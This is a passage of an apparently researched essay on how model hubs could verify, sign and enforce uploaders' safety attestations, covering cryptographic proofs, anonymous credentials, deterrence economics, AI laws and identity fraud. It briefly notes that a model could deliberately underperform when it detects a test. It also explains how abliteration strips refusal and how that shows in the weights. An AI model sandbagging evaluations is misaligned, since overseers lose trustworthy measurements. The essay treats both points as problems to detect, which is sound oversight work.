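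For a toy language model with 250,000 parameters, generating a single proof took 2,781 seconds and required a 219-gigabyte key. Each proof covered one token, so a 100-token answer would need 77 hours of computing, although many machines could share the work. Checking a proof took under three seconds.

Later systems are much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. At one run per request, a test with 1,000 requests would keep a GPU busy for four and a half days. The system in *Sable* (2026) handles models with up to 32 billion parameters and needs 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it uses a better GPU. At its reported speeds, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens would take between two and three and a half hours. Sable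 does not yet hide the weights or the questions. This hardly matters for weights that are already public, but a laboratory that wants to keep its questions secret would need a system that hides them. *Sable* describes one, FlashProve, which works at a similar speed per active parameter on a much larger model.

Other methods check only part of the computation. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a proof in 98.6 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for zkLLM, but its method detected only about 96% of tampering. A developer who faked five answers would almost certainly be caught if each had an independent 4% chance of escaping detection, but he could fake all five without being caught if the 4% consists of one kind of tampering that the method never detects.

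None of these methods helps if the test is too easy. For example, an uploader could prove that her model refused ten clumsy requests for a bomb recipe. South and colleagues concede that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A proof also wouldn't stop her from publishing only the best of many private runs. A hub could prevent much of this by choosing the test itself and making uploaders register each run in a public log before it starts, so that missing results would be visible. A model that deliberately performs badly when it detects a test would be harder to deal with, because the hardware or the proof would still certify the low score.

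These methods are pointless for the hobbyist, because repeating her public test takes less work than proving its result. Sealed hardware is useful mainly to a laboratory that must keep its test questions secret, and for now it is the more practical choice for large models.

### Signing without giving a name

Sigstore's default method permanently records the signer's email address in a public log. Sigstore warned on its blog in 2022 that this happens even if she has hidden the address on GitHub. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore to two large software collections, RubyGems and Crates.io, stalled partly over this loss of privacy. A hobbyist who signed a model this way under a pseudonym would permanently link that pseudonym to the email address she logged in with.

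An uploader who uses a pseudonym can sign with her own long-lasting key, which Maruseac and colleagues allow for in the OMS format. If she publishes the public half on her profile and signs every model with the private half, downloaders can tell that the same person signed all of them. She has to protect the key for years, and if she loses it she has no easy way to prove she is still the same person. She could instead log in to Sigstore with a Google account in her invented name, but Google could still identify her, and the account might break Google's terms.

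A signing key shows only that the same keyholder signed a set of files. The hub's operators might also want proof that somebody has checked the person behind the pseudonym, or that she is not a banned user with a new account. Cryptographers have worked on such proofs since the 1980s, though no model hub appears to use them for uploaders.

An organisation such as a bank or government office can check an uploader's passport once and give her an anonymous credential, which is a signed digital file. She keeps it on her phone and uses it to prove to the hub that a recognised issuer has checked her passport, without showing the credential itself. The issuer cannot tell where she used it. This is better for her than having a checking firm report to the hub, because the firm would know which hub account was hers. Credentials can cover other facts, so a doctoral student might prove that she belongs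 to a university without saying who she is.

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that proves only that the holder is a real person. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, which produces a different lasting pseudonym on each website. A banned uploader who came back to the hub with the same credential would have the same pseudonym, so the hub could refuse him without learning his name. He could return if he got a second credential from another issuer or borrowed a friend's. He could also hand his own credential to an AI agent.

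Speranza deals with a different problem, proving that the signer is the rightful owner of a particular software package. The package collection turns the owner's email address into a number *m* and publishes *C* = *g*ᵐ*h*ʳ, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values and *r* is a random secret. Without *r*, nobody can work back to the address or test a guess. When the owner signs a release, the certificate authority checks her login and puts a new value in her certificate, *D* = *g*ᵐ*h*ˢ, with a different secret *s*. Dividing *C* by *D* cancels the address and leaves *h*ʳ⁻ˢ. She then proves she knows *r* − *s* without revealing it, which she could not do if the two addresses were different. For 3.2 million packages, about as many as Hugging Face has models, signing and checking each took less than half a millisecond.

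With identity escrow, which Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described in 1998, the uploader gives the hub an encrypted copy of their name and a proof that an agreed third party can decrypt it. The hub cannot read the name, but the third party decrypts it if a court orders it to. Several organisations could each hold part of the key, so that none could decrypt the name alone.

| Method | What downloaders learn | Who can learn the name | Who must be trusted |
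|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore's default | The signer's email address | Anyone who can trace the address | The login company, the certificate authority and whoever watches the log |
| Her own key | The same key signed each model | Nobody, unless she gives herself away | The signer, to protect the key |
| Anonymous credential | A fact about her, such as a checked passport | The issuer, which does not see where she uses it | The issuer, to check people properly |
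| Personhood credential | One person is behind the account | The issuer, which does not see where she uses it | The issuer, to give each person only one |
| Speranza | An authorised person signed this package | The package collection, the certificate authority and the login company | All three |
| Identity escrow | Somebody can recover her name if necessary | The escrow holder, once it opens the envelope | The escrow holder and the courts that give it orders |

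Hiding names makes some abuses harder to catch. A developer can search Sigstore's ordinary log for her own email address and find signatures she never made, but she can't do this in Speranza because the entries are unreadable. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who took over both the certificate authority and a developer's account could publish in her place without anyone noticing.

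Anonymous and personhood credentials would let a hub control who publishes, but if a model caused serious harm, neither the hub nor a court could find out who uploaded it. Only escrow would let them identify the uploader, so the people who run it carry the most responsibility. A stolen key could expose every uploader at once, and the escrowed name may be false if the uploader used someone else's passport. The rules would also have to specify which countries' courts can order a name disclosed, because a hub with users all over the world will receive government orders to identify critics as well as criminals.

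## What a false attestation costs and who could punish it

Suppose the hobbyist writes on her attestation form that her model refused 185 of 200 harmful requests, when it refused 148. Her signature ties the false figure to her account and her file. Whether a hub can rely on such forms depends on how likely someone is to notice a false answer and what the uploader would then lose. Hardly anyone has tried to enforce attestations on a model hub, so most of the evidence below is drawn by analogy from laws on large developers and from self-certification in other industries. California's rule for hosts is the main exception.

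### Lies, carelessness and honest mistakes

If the hobbyist invented the 185, she lied. If she tested an early version and did not retest it after further training, she was careless, because the form asked about the published file and she could have checked. If she ran the test properly, but the model that graded the answers counted evasive replies as refusals, she made an honest error.

Downloaders suffer the same harm in all three cases. A teacher who chose the model for a school writing club because it seemed to refuse nearly all harmful requests would get one that complies with about a quarter of them. Some of the harm falls on people who never visited the hub, such as anyone who receives a phishing email that the model helped to write.

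Lies harm honest uploaders more than honest mistakes do, because some mistakes make a model look worse than it is, whereas hardly anyone lies to make their own model look bad. Someone who paid for a proper test and reported a mediocre result has to compete with an invented score. George Akerlof argued in 1970 that if buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, and owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, uploaders who see that invented scores do just as well will stop paying for tests.

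A false attestation harms the hub if the hub relied on it, for example by skipping a review or putting the model on its trending list. The hub can revoke these privileges, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Visitors who learn that one badge was false may also stop trusting the others.

An honest error in an attestation may do as much harm as a lie, but it should only require a correction. If the hub banned people for grading mistakes, careful uploaders would leave the form blank, and the hub would lose its best information. Carelessness might deserve a warning, then a penalty if it happens again. To help tell errors from lies, the hub could require uploaders to keep the model's answers from each test. Someone who made an honest error could produce the answers and show where the grader went wrong. A liar would have to fabricate them, which takes work, and anyone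 could compare the fakes with what the model actually writes.

### When lying pays

An uploader who cares only about money will compare what a lie saves with what it is likely to cost. Let *C* be the cost of the test she skips, *p* the chance that somebody detects the lie, *q* the chance that whoever punishes her manages to collect, and *S* the size of the sanction. Lying pays when

*C* > *p* × *q* × *S*.

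This is a simple version of the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker published in 1968. In an invented example, the test would have cost $2,000, the chance of detection is 5%, and the chance of collecting the sanction is 90%. The sanction must then exceed 2,000 ÷ (0.05 × 0.9), or about $44,400. The table shows how this minimum changes with the odds, which are also invented.

| Chance of detection | Sanction needed if 90% likely to be collected | Sanction needed if 10% likely to be collected |
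|---|---|---|
| 1% | $222,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 5% | $44,400 | $400,000 |
| 50% | $4,400 | $40,000 |

Few hobbyists could pay any of the larger sums, so raising the nominal fine soon stops helping. Better detection doesn't have this drawback.

The formula assumes that enforcers never convict an honest uploader. If they do so with probability *e*, honesty also carries a risk, and lying stops paying only when *S* exceeds *C* ÷ ((*p* − *e*) × *q*). If *e* is 1%, the required sanction rises from $44,400 to about $55,600, and an honest uploader who fills in the form faces an expected penalty of $500, so she might reasonably decide not to fill it in. The formula also leaves out income from lying. If an uploader sells services based on her model, *C* should include the extra sales.

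The penalty a hub can impose on its own is closing the account. It doesn't need a court to do this, so it can always enforce the penalty, but the penalty can't exceed what the account is worth to its owner. If the hobbyist values her name and following at $5,000, a 5% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $250, which is too little to deter her from lying to save $2,000. The hub would have to catch more than 40% of lies to deter her. Someone who opened an account that morning to publish one file loses only that account, so even certain detection won't deter him. Fines won't deter him either if nobody can find him.

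Most people don't calculate like this, and many would tell the truth even without a sanction. The formula describes the minority who wouldn't. A hub has to worry about them because one false statement about a capable model could matter more than thousands of true ones about harmless models.

### How anyone would find out

The simplest way to expose a false score is to repeat the test, which is possible for the hobbyist's score because she used a public set of questions. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run probably won't give exactly 148 refusals again. If the model refuses 74% of the time, two runs of 200 requests would typically differ by up to nine refusals, and by more than 17 about one time in twenty. A second run that found 140 would therefore not show that her score was false, but if she had reported 185 and the second run found 148, the gap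 would be hard to explain. A hub that repeats tests should publish the margin it allows.

Repeating tests can also be cheap. As mentioned earlier, 1,000 requests to a model with 8 billion parameters cost 60 cents on an ordinary graphics processor. At that price, a hub could run a public refusal test on 2,400 new models a day for a little over $500,000 a year. This is only a rough estimate, because larger models would cost more and many uploads aren't language models. But the sum is small beside the roughly $150 million that Hugging Face earns in a year, and the testing would raise the chance of detecting a false score on a public test from a few per cent to near certainty.

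A hub can expose false answers about what an uploader changed by comparing the derivative with its base model. It can send both models the same requests, and it can sometimes find evidence in the weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that refusal in the models they studied depended largely on one direction in the model's internal space, which can be written as a unit vector *r*. The usual way to abliterate a model replaces each relevant weight matrix *W* with *W* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*), so every column of the difference between the new matrix and the original is a multiple of *r*. Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to produce this pattern. Fine-tuning or compressing the model after abliteration would blur the pattern, so its absence doesn't show that the uploader answered truthfully.

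Relying on user complaints costs the hub less, but it works only if people use the model and bother to report problems. Users will report a popular model that fails in obvious ways. They are much less likely to report that a model helps with a pathogen, since whoever discovers this may have been looking for that help.

Whistleblowers can expose false claims that outsiders can't test. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects people who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to regulators or employers (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). In 2025 the Georgia Tech Research Corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle a lawsuit begun by two people who had worked on the university's cybersecurity team. The US government alleged that Georgia Tech had given the Defense Department a security score of 98 for a fictitious environment rather than for the systems that handled defence data.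 The settlement included no finding of liability. An outsider could hardly have discovered such a mismatch, which resembles testing one version of a model and publishing another. But most models on Hugging Face come from single-member accounts, and an uploader who works alone has no colleague to report a false attestation.

False claims are most likely to go undetected when outsiders cannot repeat the work, as with a laboratory's score on secret questions or its account of what it removed from the training data. Sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs could verify some test scores but not the other claims. Claims that outsiders cannot check also tend to be the most expensive to establish honestly. A serious biology test needs experts, weeks of work and questions that stay secret, so faking the result saves a great deal and is hard to detect. Lying about a refusal test on public questions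 saves almost nothing, because the test costs very little to run, and outsiders can easily catch the lie by repeating it. The incentive to lie is therefore strongest for the claims that matter most for capable models.

Auditors with access to the secrets are the obvious remedy. In September 2026 California passed two laws that should make such auditors easier to find. According to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, who from 2029 must meet standards of independence and keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with laws and standards. AB 1405's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told CBS News (*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*) that industry could not be expected to "simply grade its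 own homework". Someone would still have to pay the auditor, and hobbyists, unlike laboratories, can't afford to.

### What a hub, a customer or a consumer agency could do

The hub can act fastest, by correcting the page, adding a warning, removing the model or banning the account. These measures suit false scores on public tests, where the falsehood is easy to detect and the uploader wants to keep their reputation. They do little against an uploader who got what they wanted from the first day's downloads.

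A hub could write a penalty into its terms, so that an uploader who certifies falsely owes it $44,400. Courts in the United States and England generally refuse to enforce a contractual sum that is out of all proportion to the harm it covers, and the hub's own loss from one false model card would usually be small. The hub could sue for its actual loss, but a lawsuit against an individual in another country would probably cost more than it recovered. Downloaders would also have difficulty suing, because common open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 provide the files "as is", without any warranty. A company that relied on a false test score would first have to explain why the statement on the model card counted when the licence disclaimed all promises. Deliberate fraud would give it a better case than an honest error.

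Consumer-protection law is more promising against businesses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it nationally in the US, can act against misleading claims without proving that the company intended to deceive. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy. The settlement required Workado to have evidence for future claims and to notify customers, but it included no fine. This is typical for a first offence, and by the formula above, such a settlement deters very little unless the publicity harms the business. A hobbyist who gives her models away may not be engaged in commerce, and the FTC has little reason to pursue her.

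The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Don Beyer, would give the FTC a clearer duty by requiring it to write rules on what developers must publish. Developers would have to report how their models performed on tests and how they respond to questions about biological weapons or hacking. Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, which can carry fines. The bill would cover models with more than 10 million downloads a month and models that people could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. It has a sensible rule for derivatives, whose makers would link to the base model's disclosures and report only their own changes. But it exempts any "fully open-source model" without defining the phrase. Depending on how the FTC read it, the exemption could exclude most of the models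 on a hub, or only those published with their training data and code. The bill is still a proposal. When Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) was last updated in August, the only enacted law on its selective list was the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images.

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that model developers should answer for testing and release decisions, distributors such as Hugging Face for provenance and file integrity, and users for deliberate misuse. It prefers the rules for cars to those for drugs, because car makers certify that their vehicles meet government standards without waiting for approval. The comparison is a good one, but a hub could copy only the spot checks in the American system, where the regulator buys cars and tests them. It could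 not copy the detailed standards that car makers certify against or the regulator's power to order a recall.

### From perjury to a civil fine

Lying to a private website is not usually a crime in itself. The main American false-statement offences protect the government. Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. A law can also make it a crime to lie to a platform. For example, a developer who contests a copyright takedown in the US has to swear, under penalty of perjury, that she believes the takedown was a mistake. No American law provides a similar penalty for a false attestation about a model's safety.

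California's Senate Bill 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024, would have made developers of the most expensive models certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that they had met the bill's safety requirements. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison. Opponents, including the start-up investor Y Combinator, warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. Wiener answered, correctly, that perjury requires a deliberate lie, which excludes careless statements and honest errors. But the prospect of having to explain an error to a prosecutor would frighten some people who had done nothing wrong.

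The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024) lists ten amendments between March and late August. In mid-August, Wiener announced changes that replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties and abolished the proposed state office. He said a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. The changes also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a model, so hobbyists and university groups would have had nothing to certify. The legislature passed the bill without the perjury clause, so Governor Gavin Newsom's veto on 29 September 2024 was not a judgement on perjury. According to the United States Studies Centre, he said that the bill overreached and applied stringent standards to basic AI functions.

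A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, who called SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law. Announcing the signing, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) quoted the experts Newsom had consulted, who described their approach as "trust but verify". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53.

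SB 53 forbids a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model or how the developer manages that risk. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it also may not mislead people about whether it follows its own published safety plan. Both rules exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. They still reach further than perjury would have, because a company that sincerely but unreasonably relied on an outdated test could break them.

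The state attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller company that trained such a model and lied about it would break the law but not face this fine. At the invented odds used above, a 5% chance of detection and a 90% chance of collection, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $45,000. That would not discourage a company from skipping a test programme worth several million dollars. The real chance of detection is probably higher, because a large laboratory has many employees who could report a lie. A public lie would also damage the laboratory's reputation with customers and governments.

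New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited knowingly false or materially misleading statements in the documents that large developers must produce. Amendments finished in 2026 brought the Act close to California's law, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request.

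If the large laboratory from the earlier examples trained on a sufficient scale, all three laws would apply to what it wrote on a model card. They would not apply to the other uploaders in those examples. A fine-tuner counts only her own computing towards California's threshold, so she could strip the refusals from a frontier model, publish a false refusal score and break neither American law. For the great majority of uploaders, only the hub's own rules address a false attestation about safety.

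### California's rule for hosts

However, a rule in California's AI Transparency Act gives hubs a reason to demand certificates from everybody who makes image, video or audio models. The Act requires the makers of generative AI systems to put a hidden label in the media those systems produce, with the provider's name, the system and version, the date and a unique identifier. It doesn't require labels in text, so it has no bearing on a language model that can write malware.

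From 1 January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) forbids a "GenAI hosting platform" to "knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" as the Act requires. The rule covers websites of any size that offer model weights or source code for download, free or paid. The definition is missing a word and refers awkwardly to "a resident of the state". It probably means any site from which Californians can download, though a court could read it as covering only systems that Californians made. The attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation. The Act counts each day as a separate violation for model makers, social media platforms and camera manufacturers, but does not list hosting platforms.

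The rule at first posed little risk to hubs, because the duty to label applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, which belong to a small number of companies with lawyers. Senate Bill 1000 removed that threshold. The Senate passed it 33 to 1, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) recorded no opposition in June. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) confirms that the Act now applies to anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. That appears to include a person who fine-tunes an image model at home and uploads it.

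The signed law also requires labelling only where it is technically feasible. The software that runs an image generator's weights usually adds the label after the image is produced, so anyone who runs open weights in different software gets an unlabelled one. Developers can train some models to hide a mark in the pixels, but a user who has the weights may be able to train it away. Until a court or the attorney general decides, hubs will have to guess whether the feasibility clause excuses most open-weight image models or whether most of them break the rule.

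GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs objected to a different part of the bill. The draft they saw in June would have made developers revoke the licence of a user who broke the labelling rules, and the coalition argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable. Kühn (2026), writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, replied that GitHub had misunderstood how free-software licences work and that the AI systems in question weren't free software. By then the draft limited the duty to licensees the developer could identify and did not require developers to monitor anyone, so the dispute matters less to hubs than the word "knowingly" does.

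A hub with millions of models cannot run each one to check whether it labels its output. If a court would consider only what the hub knew, the cheapest protection is to have uploaders tick a box stating that their model labels its media or produces only text. If the statement turns out to be false, the hub can show that it relied on the uploader's word and removed the model once it learned the truth. Without that record, the hub would have to argue about what its staff had noticed. If officials could show that a hub knew of 10,000 image models that did not label their output (an invented number), and each counted as one violation, the penalty would be $50 million, a third of Hugging Face's annualised revenue.

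A hub might also prefer not to ask, because an uploader who truthfully answers "no" gives it the knowledge that makes hosting unlawful. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so not asking is risky. A hub that does ask will probably publish only models whose uploaders answer "yes". People who made an image model by merging several others, and who don't know whether any of them marks its output, would then have to guess, lie or leave the hub. The form would collect many false statements, most of them careless, and would protect the hub from a fine without telling visitors much. All this is a prediction from the wording of the law, and no hub appears to have announced such a certificate.

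The June draft contained another clause that hubs should check for in the final law. It prohibited a provider from requiring users to give more personal information than the Act strictly required before they could access its system. Read literally, this would stop the maker of an image model from using a gate that collects downloaders' contact details.

### What happened when others certified themselves

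Since December 2020 Apple has required app developers to fill in an App Store label themselves, describing what data their apps collect. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) tested these labels on 1,759 iPhone apps from the UK store by searching each app's code for known tracking software and recording what the app sent over the network when first opened. About 22% of the apps declared that they collected no data. Of these, 80% contained at least one tracking library and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as they started. Contacting a tracker doesn't always count as collecting data under Apple's definition, so these percentages overstate the number of false labels, but they are still far too high for anyone to trust a label that reads "no data collected".

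Google's equivalent labels did little better. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of the 40 most popular Android apps with the apps' own privacy policies, and gave 16 its lowest grade and only six a good one. Some of the contradictions were obvious from reading both documents, which suggests that nobody at Google was comparing them.

Many of the errors were probably not lies. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels* (2022), Li, Reiman and colleagues watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for apps they had made. The developers misunderstood Apple's terms and overlooked data that other companies' components collected. Twelve people are too few to give an error rate. But an app developer who forgets what an advertising component does is in much the same position as a fine-tuner who cannot see how somebody else trained the base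 model. Asking signers only about what they did themselves should prevent many such errors on a hub.

Another danger, seen with web trust seals, is that untrustworthy uploaders may be the keenest to sign. In the 2000s, websites displayed seals from companies such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard, suspected that TRUSTe didn't check applicants carefully. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, he matched roughly half a million popular websites with data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited sites, downloaded their programs and signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much spam arrived. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

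His explanation is that an honest, well-known site gains little from a seal while a dubious one gains a lot, so dubious sites are more likely to apply if the checks are lax. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which looked at applicants' histories more closely, were slightly safer than average. In 2014 TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the FTC's complaint that it had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews. A hub that gave a "safety attested" badge to anyone who ticked a box could expect the same pattern, because uploaders with something to hide would gain the most from the badge. Judging by the Bureau's results, the checks need not be elaborate, but there have to be some.

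The US government's secure-software form comes closest to the attestation that a hub might use, because the signer vouches for how her company made a product. After hackers reached several federal agencies through a tampered SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered stricter rules for suppliers in 2021. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final form in March 2024. A company's chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind it, had to certify that the company built its software in a secure environment, tracked where its components came from and checked for vulnerabilities, unless the company submitted an approved outside assessment instead. The form warned that wilfully false answers could be a federal crime. Software that anyone could obtain for free was exempt, so a model-hub form with the same exemption would leave out nearly every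 uploader.

The form relied on the signers' honesty. In January 2025, in his last week in office, President Biden ordered CISA to start checking the statements and encouraged officials to refer any that failed the check to the attorney general. President Trump deleted these instructions in June 2025, before the checks had begun. No prosecution for a false form appears to have become public. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement, calling it burdensome and unproven, though agencies may still ask suppliers for the form. The form had been compulsory for less than two years, and nobody seems to have measured whether the companies that signed it wrote safer software.

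## False identities, throwaway accounts and uploads that move elsewhere

If a hub required everyone who uploads a capable model to prove who they are, some uploaders might present an invented identity or someone else's. Others might give their real names but live where no court would enforce a penalty against them, or publish on a site that doesn't ask. Nobody appears to have measured how often any of this would happen on a model hub, so the evidence comes from analogies with signed software, shell companies, domain names and online video.

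### Malware with a verified publisher

Windows warns people before they run a program whose publisher it cannot verify. To avoid the warning, a software company applies to a certificate authority, which checks the company's identity and issues a certificate for signing its programs. Criminals want certificates too, partly because antivirus programs often skip signed files, as Kim, Kwon and Dumitras point out in *Certified Malware*.

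By 2017 they could buy a certificate ready-made. Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 forums and found four leading sellers. The two most active charged $350 to $500 for an ordinary certificate. Certificates that involved a stricter identity check and a hardware key sent by post cost up to $3,000. The researchers recorded the stock of one seller's online shop every five minutes for 104 days and counted 41 sales totalling $16,150. New stock often sold out within a day.

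The sellers claimed that their certificates came straight from the authorities and were not stolen. To test this, Kozák and colleagues collected 14,221 malware files with valid signatures and looked at who had supposedly published them. During the 104 days, the authority Thawte had issued five of the certificates to British companies, each on a day when the shop put a Thawte certificate on sale. The companies were young, some only about a month old, and most had nothing to do with software. The researchers could not tell whether somebody had set up the companies for this purpose or had impersonated real ones. A hub that verified organisations by looking them up in a company register could make the same mistake.

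A much larger study, *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026), examined 3.2 million signed malicious files, which carried 23,252 certificates from recognised authorities. The team could work out what had gone wrong for only 602 certificates. In 284 cases somebody had stolen a legitimate publisher's signing key, in 193 the applicant had used a real company's identity, and in 125 the applicant had invented one. The last two figures are uncertain because the team counted an identity as stolen whenever the company appeared in a database of registered firms, so a shell company registered by the criminals would be counted as a stolen identity. The 602 are also not a random sample, since the method starts from the reasons that authorities gave for cancelling certificates. The study therefore shows that all three things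 happen, but it can't show which is most common.

Stolen keys are a problem for identity checks because the company that owns the key passed its check honestly. The equivalent on a hub is a hijacked account. Zhao and colleagues found that malware signed with a stolen key went undetected for 66 days on average, compared with 25 days for a stolen identity and 39 for an invented one. The repository that impersonated OpenAI reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in only 18 hours.

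Zhao and colleagues also found that abusers deliberately applied for certificates through authorities in countries with lax identity checks. If a hub accepted proof from a dozen verification firms, dishonest uploaders would presumably find the weakest, and the other eleven would make little difference. Authorities had cancelled only 17.6% of the certificates that signed malware. The researchers also identified 3,484 groups of certificates in which one holder had obtained several, often under slightly altered names, so that cancelling one left the rest working. A hub would have the same trouble with throwaway accounts unless its verification firm could tell it that two accounts belonged to the same person.

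### Asking for an untraceable company

Criminals can also hide behind a genuine company if whoever sets it up never asks who the owner is. International rules require that shell companies, which have no real business, be traceable to their owners. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether the firms that form such companies follow the rules. In 2010 and 2011 they made 7,146 email approaches to about 3,800 firms, posing as 21 invented consultants from different countries. The consultants wanted a company for the usual reasons (less tax, limited liability, confidentiality) and asked about the cost and the identity documents required. *Global Shell Games*, the original report, describes some of them as resembling money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers.

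Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that most of the firms they approached about setting up a company never replied, and that 22% of those that did asked for no identification. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 11 firms to be offered an untraceable company. The average was about 10 in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and more than 25 in the offshore tax havens that rich countries criticise. In the United States, 78% of approaches got no reply, but over 40% of the firms that replied asked for no identification.

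The firms also took little account of how suspicious the customer looked. This is a bad sign for any scheme that relies on checking risky customers more closely, as banks are supposed to do and a hub would have to. However, the researchers recorded offers and did not complete purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport before taking the money.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, after a decade in which many governments had tightened their rules. This time, 10% of approaches produced an offer that required no identification, compared with 8.7% in the first experiment. Findley and colleagues treat the apparent worsening as tentative because the second search for firms was more thorough and the industry had changed. They are more confident that it is hard to see any improvement.

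Governments set up public registers of company owners, but many of these registers did not verify what people entered. The British register, for example, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Britain has since begun to require company directors to prove their identity. A hub that relies on a register without identity checks is still relying on the applicant's unverified claims.

### Finding the false identities

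Checking a document for flaws may expose a forgery but not a borrowed document, which is genuine and names a real person. The checker also has to establish that the applicant is that person. Even then, the applicant may have agreed to front for somebody else, which the paperwork would not reveal.

False identities are also likely to be rare, which makes them hard to find without bothering honest people. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 uploaders have false identities, and a check catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of honest uploaders. It would flag 90 false identities and 198 honest uploaders, so more than two-thirds of the people flagged would be honest. The ten false identities that passed would have a "verified" badge, and visitors might be less careful with files from those accounts than if the hub had checked nobody.

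A stricter check would catch more of the ten but also block more honest people. A hub can do better by using what it knows about the upload, information a passport checker doesn't have. A month-old company with no history that uploads a modified version of a famous model deserves a second look, even if its documents pass the check. A careful hub would hold the file for review and ask questions before refusing the uploader.

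### Real names beyond the reach of a court

Some of the most capable open-weight models come from Chinese laboratories that publish under their own names, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A hub could confirm their identities in minutes, but it would learn nothing new. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites DeepSeek, which released its R1 model openly in January 2025 despite American restrictions on the chips it could buy. An identity check doesn't address the main worry about such releases, which is what the models can do.

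Identity verification doesn't do much to make attestations enforceable abroad either. If a foreign laboratory falsely certified a test, an American regulator would know whom to fine but might still collect nothing. In the earlier deterrence calculation, the chance of collecting would be close to zero. The same is true for an individual fine-tuner abroad.

Knowing an uploader's identity is still useful when the uploader has business to lose. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed, and calls for cooperation with China on dangerous models. He sees the real enforcement problem as companies and servers outside US jurisdiction, not open weights themselves. The threat of losing market access should influence a laboratory that sells services to American companies. It would have less influence on one that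 only gives its weights away, and none on a group that a hostile government pays to publish.

### Spammers leave .cn

The clearest evidence of relocation comes from spam. For much of 2007 and 2008, anyone could register a web address ending in .cn, China's national domain, for one yuan, then at most about 15 US cents. Spammers used these addresses once and threw them away. An expert quoted by Krebs on Security (2010) said a single person would typically register hundreds or thousands a day.

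On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require a paper application with a photocopy of the applicant's identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the effects using three feeds of spam email, a blacklist and the registration dates of 1,000 spam domains. New spam registrations in .cn almost stopped within days. By mid-January spammers were registering addresses in Russia's .ru domain as fast as they had previously registered .cn addresses, and the total volume of spam had not changed.

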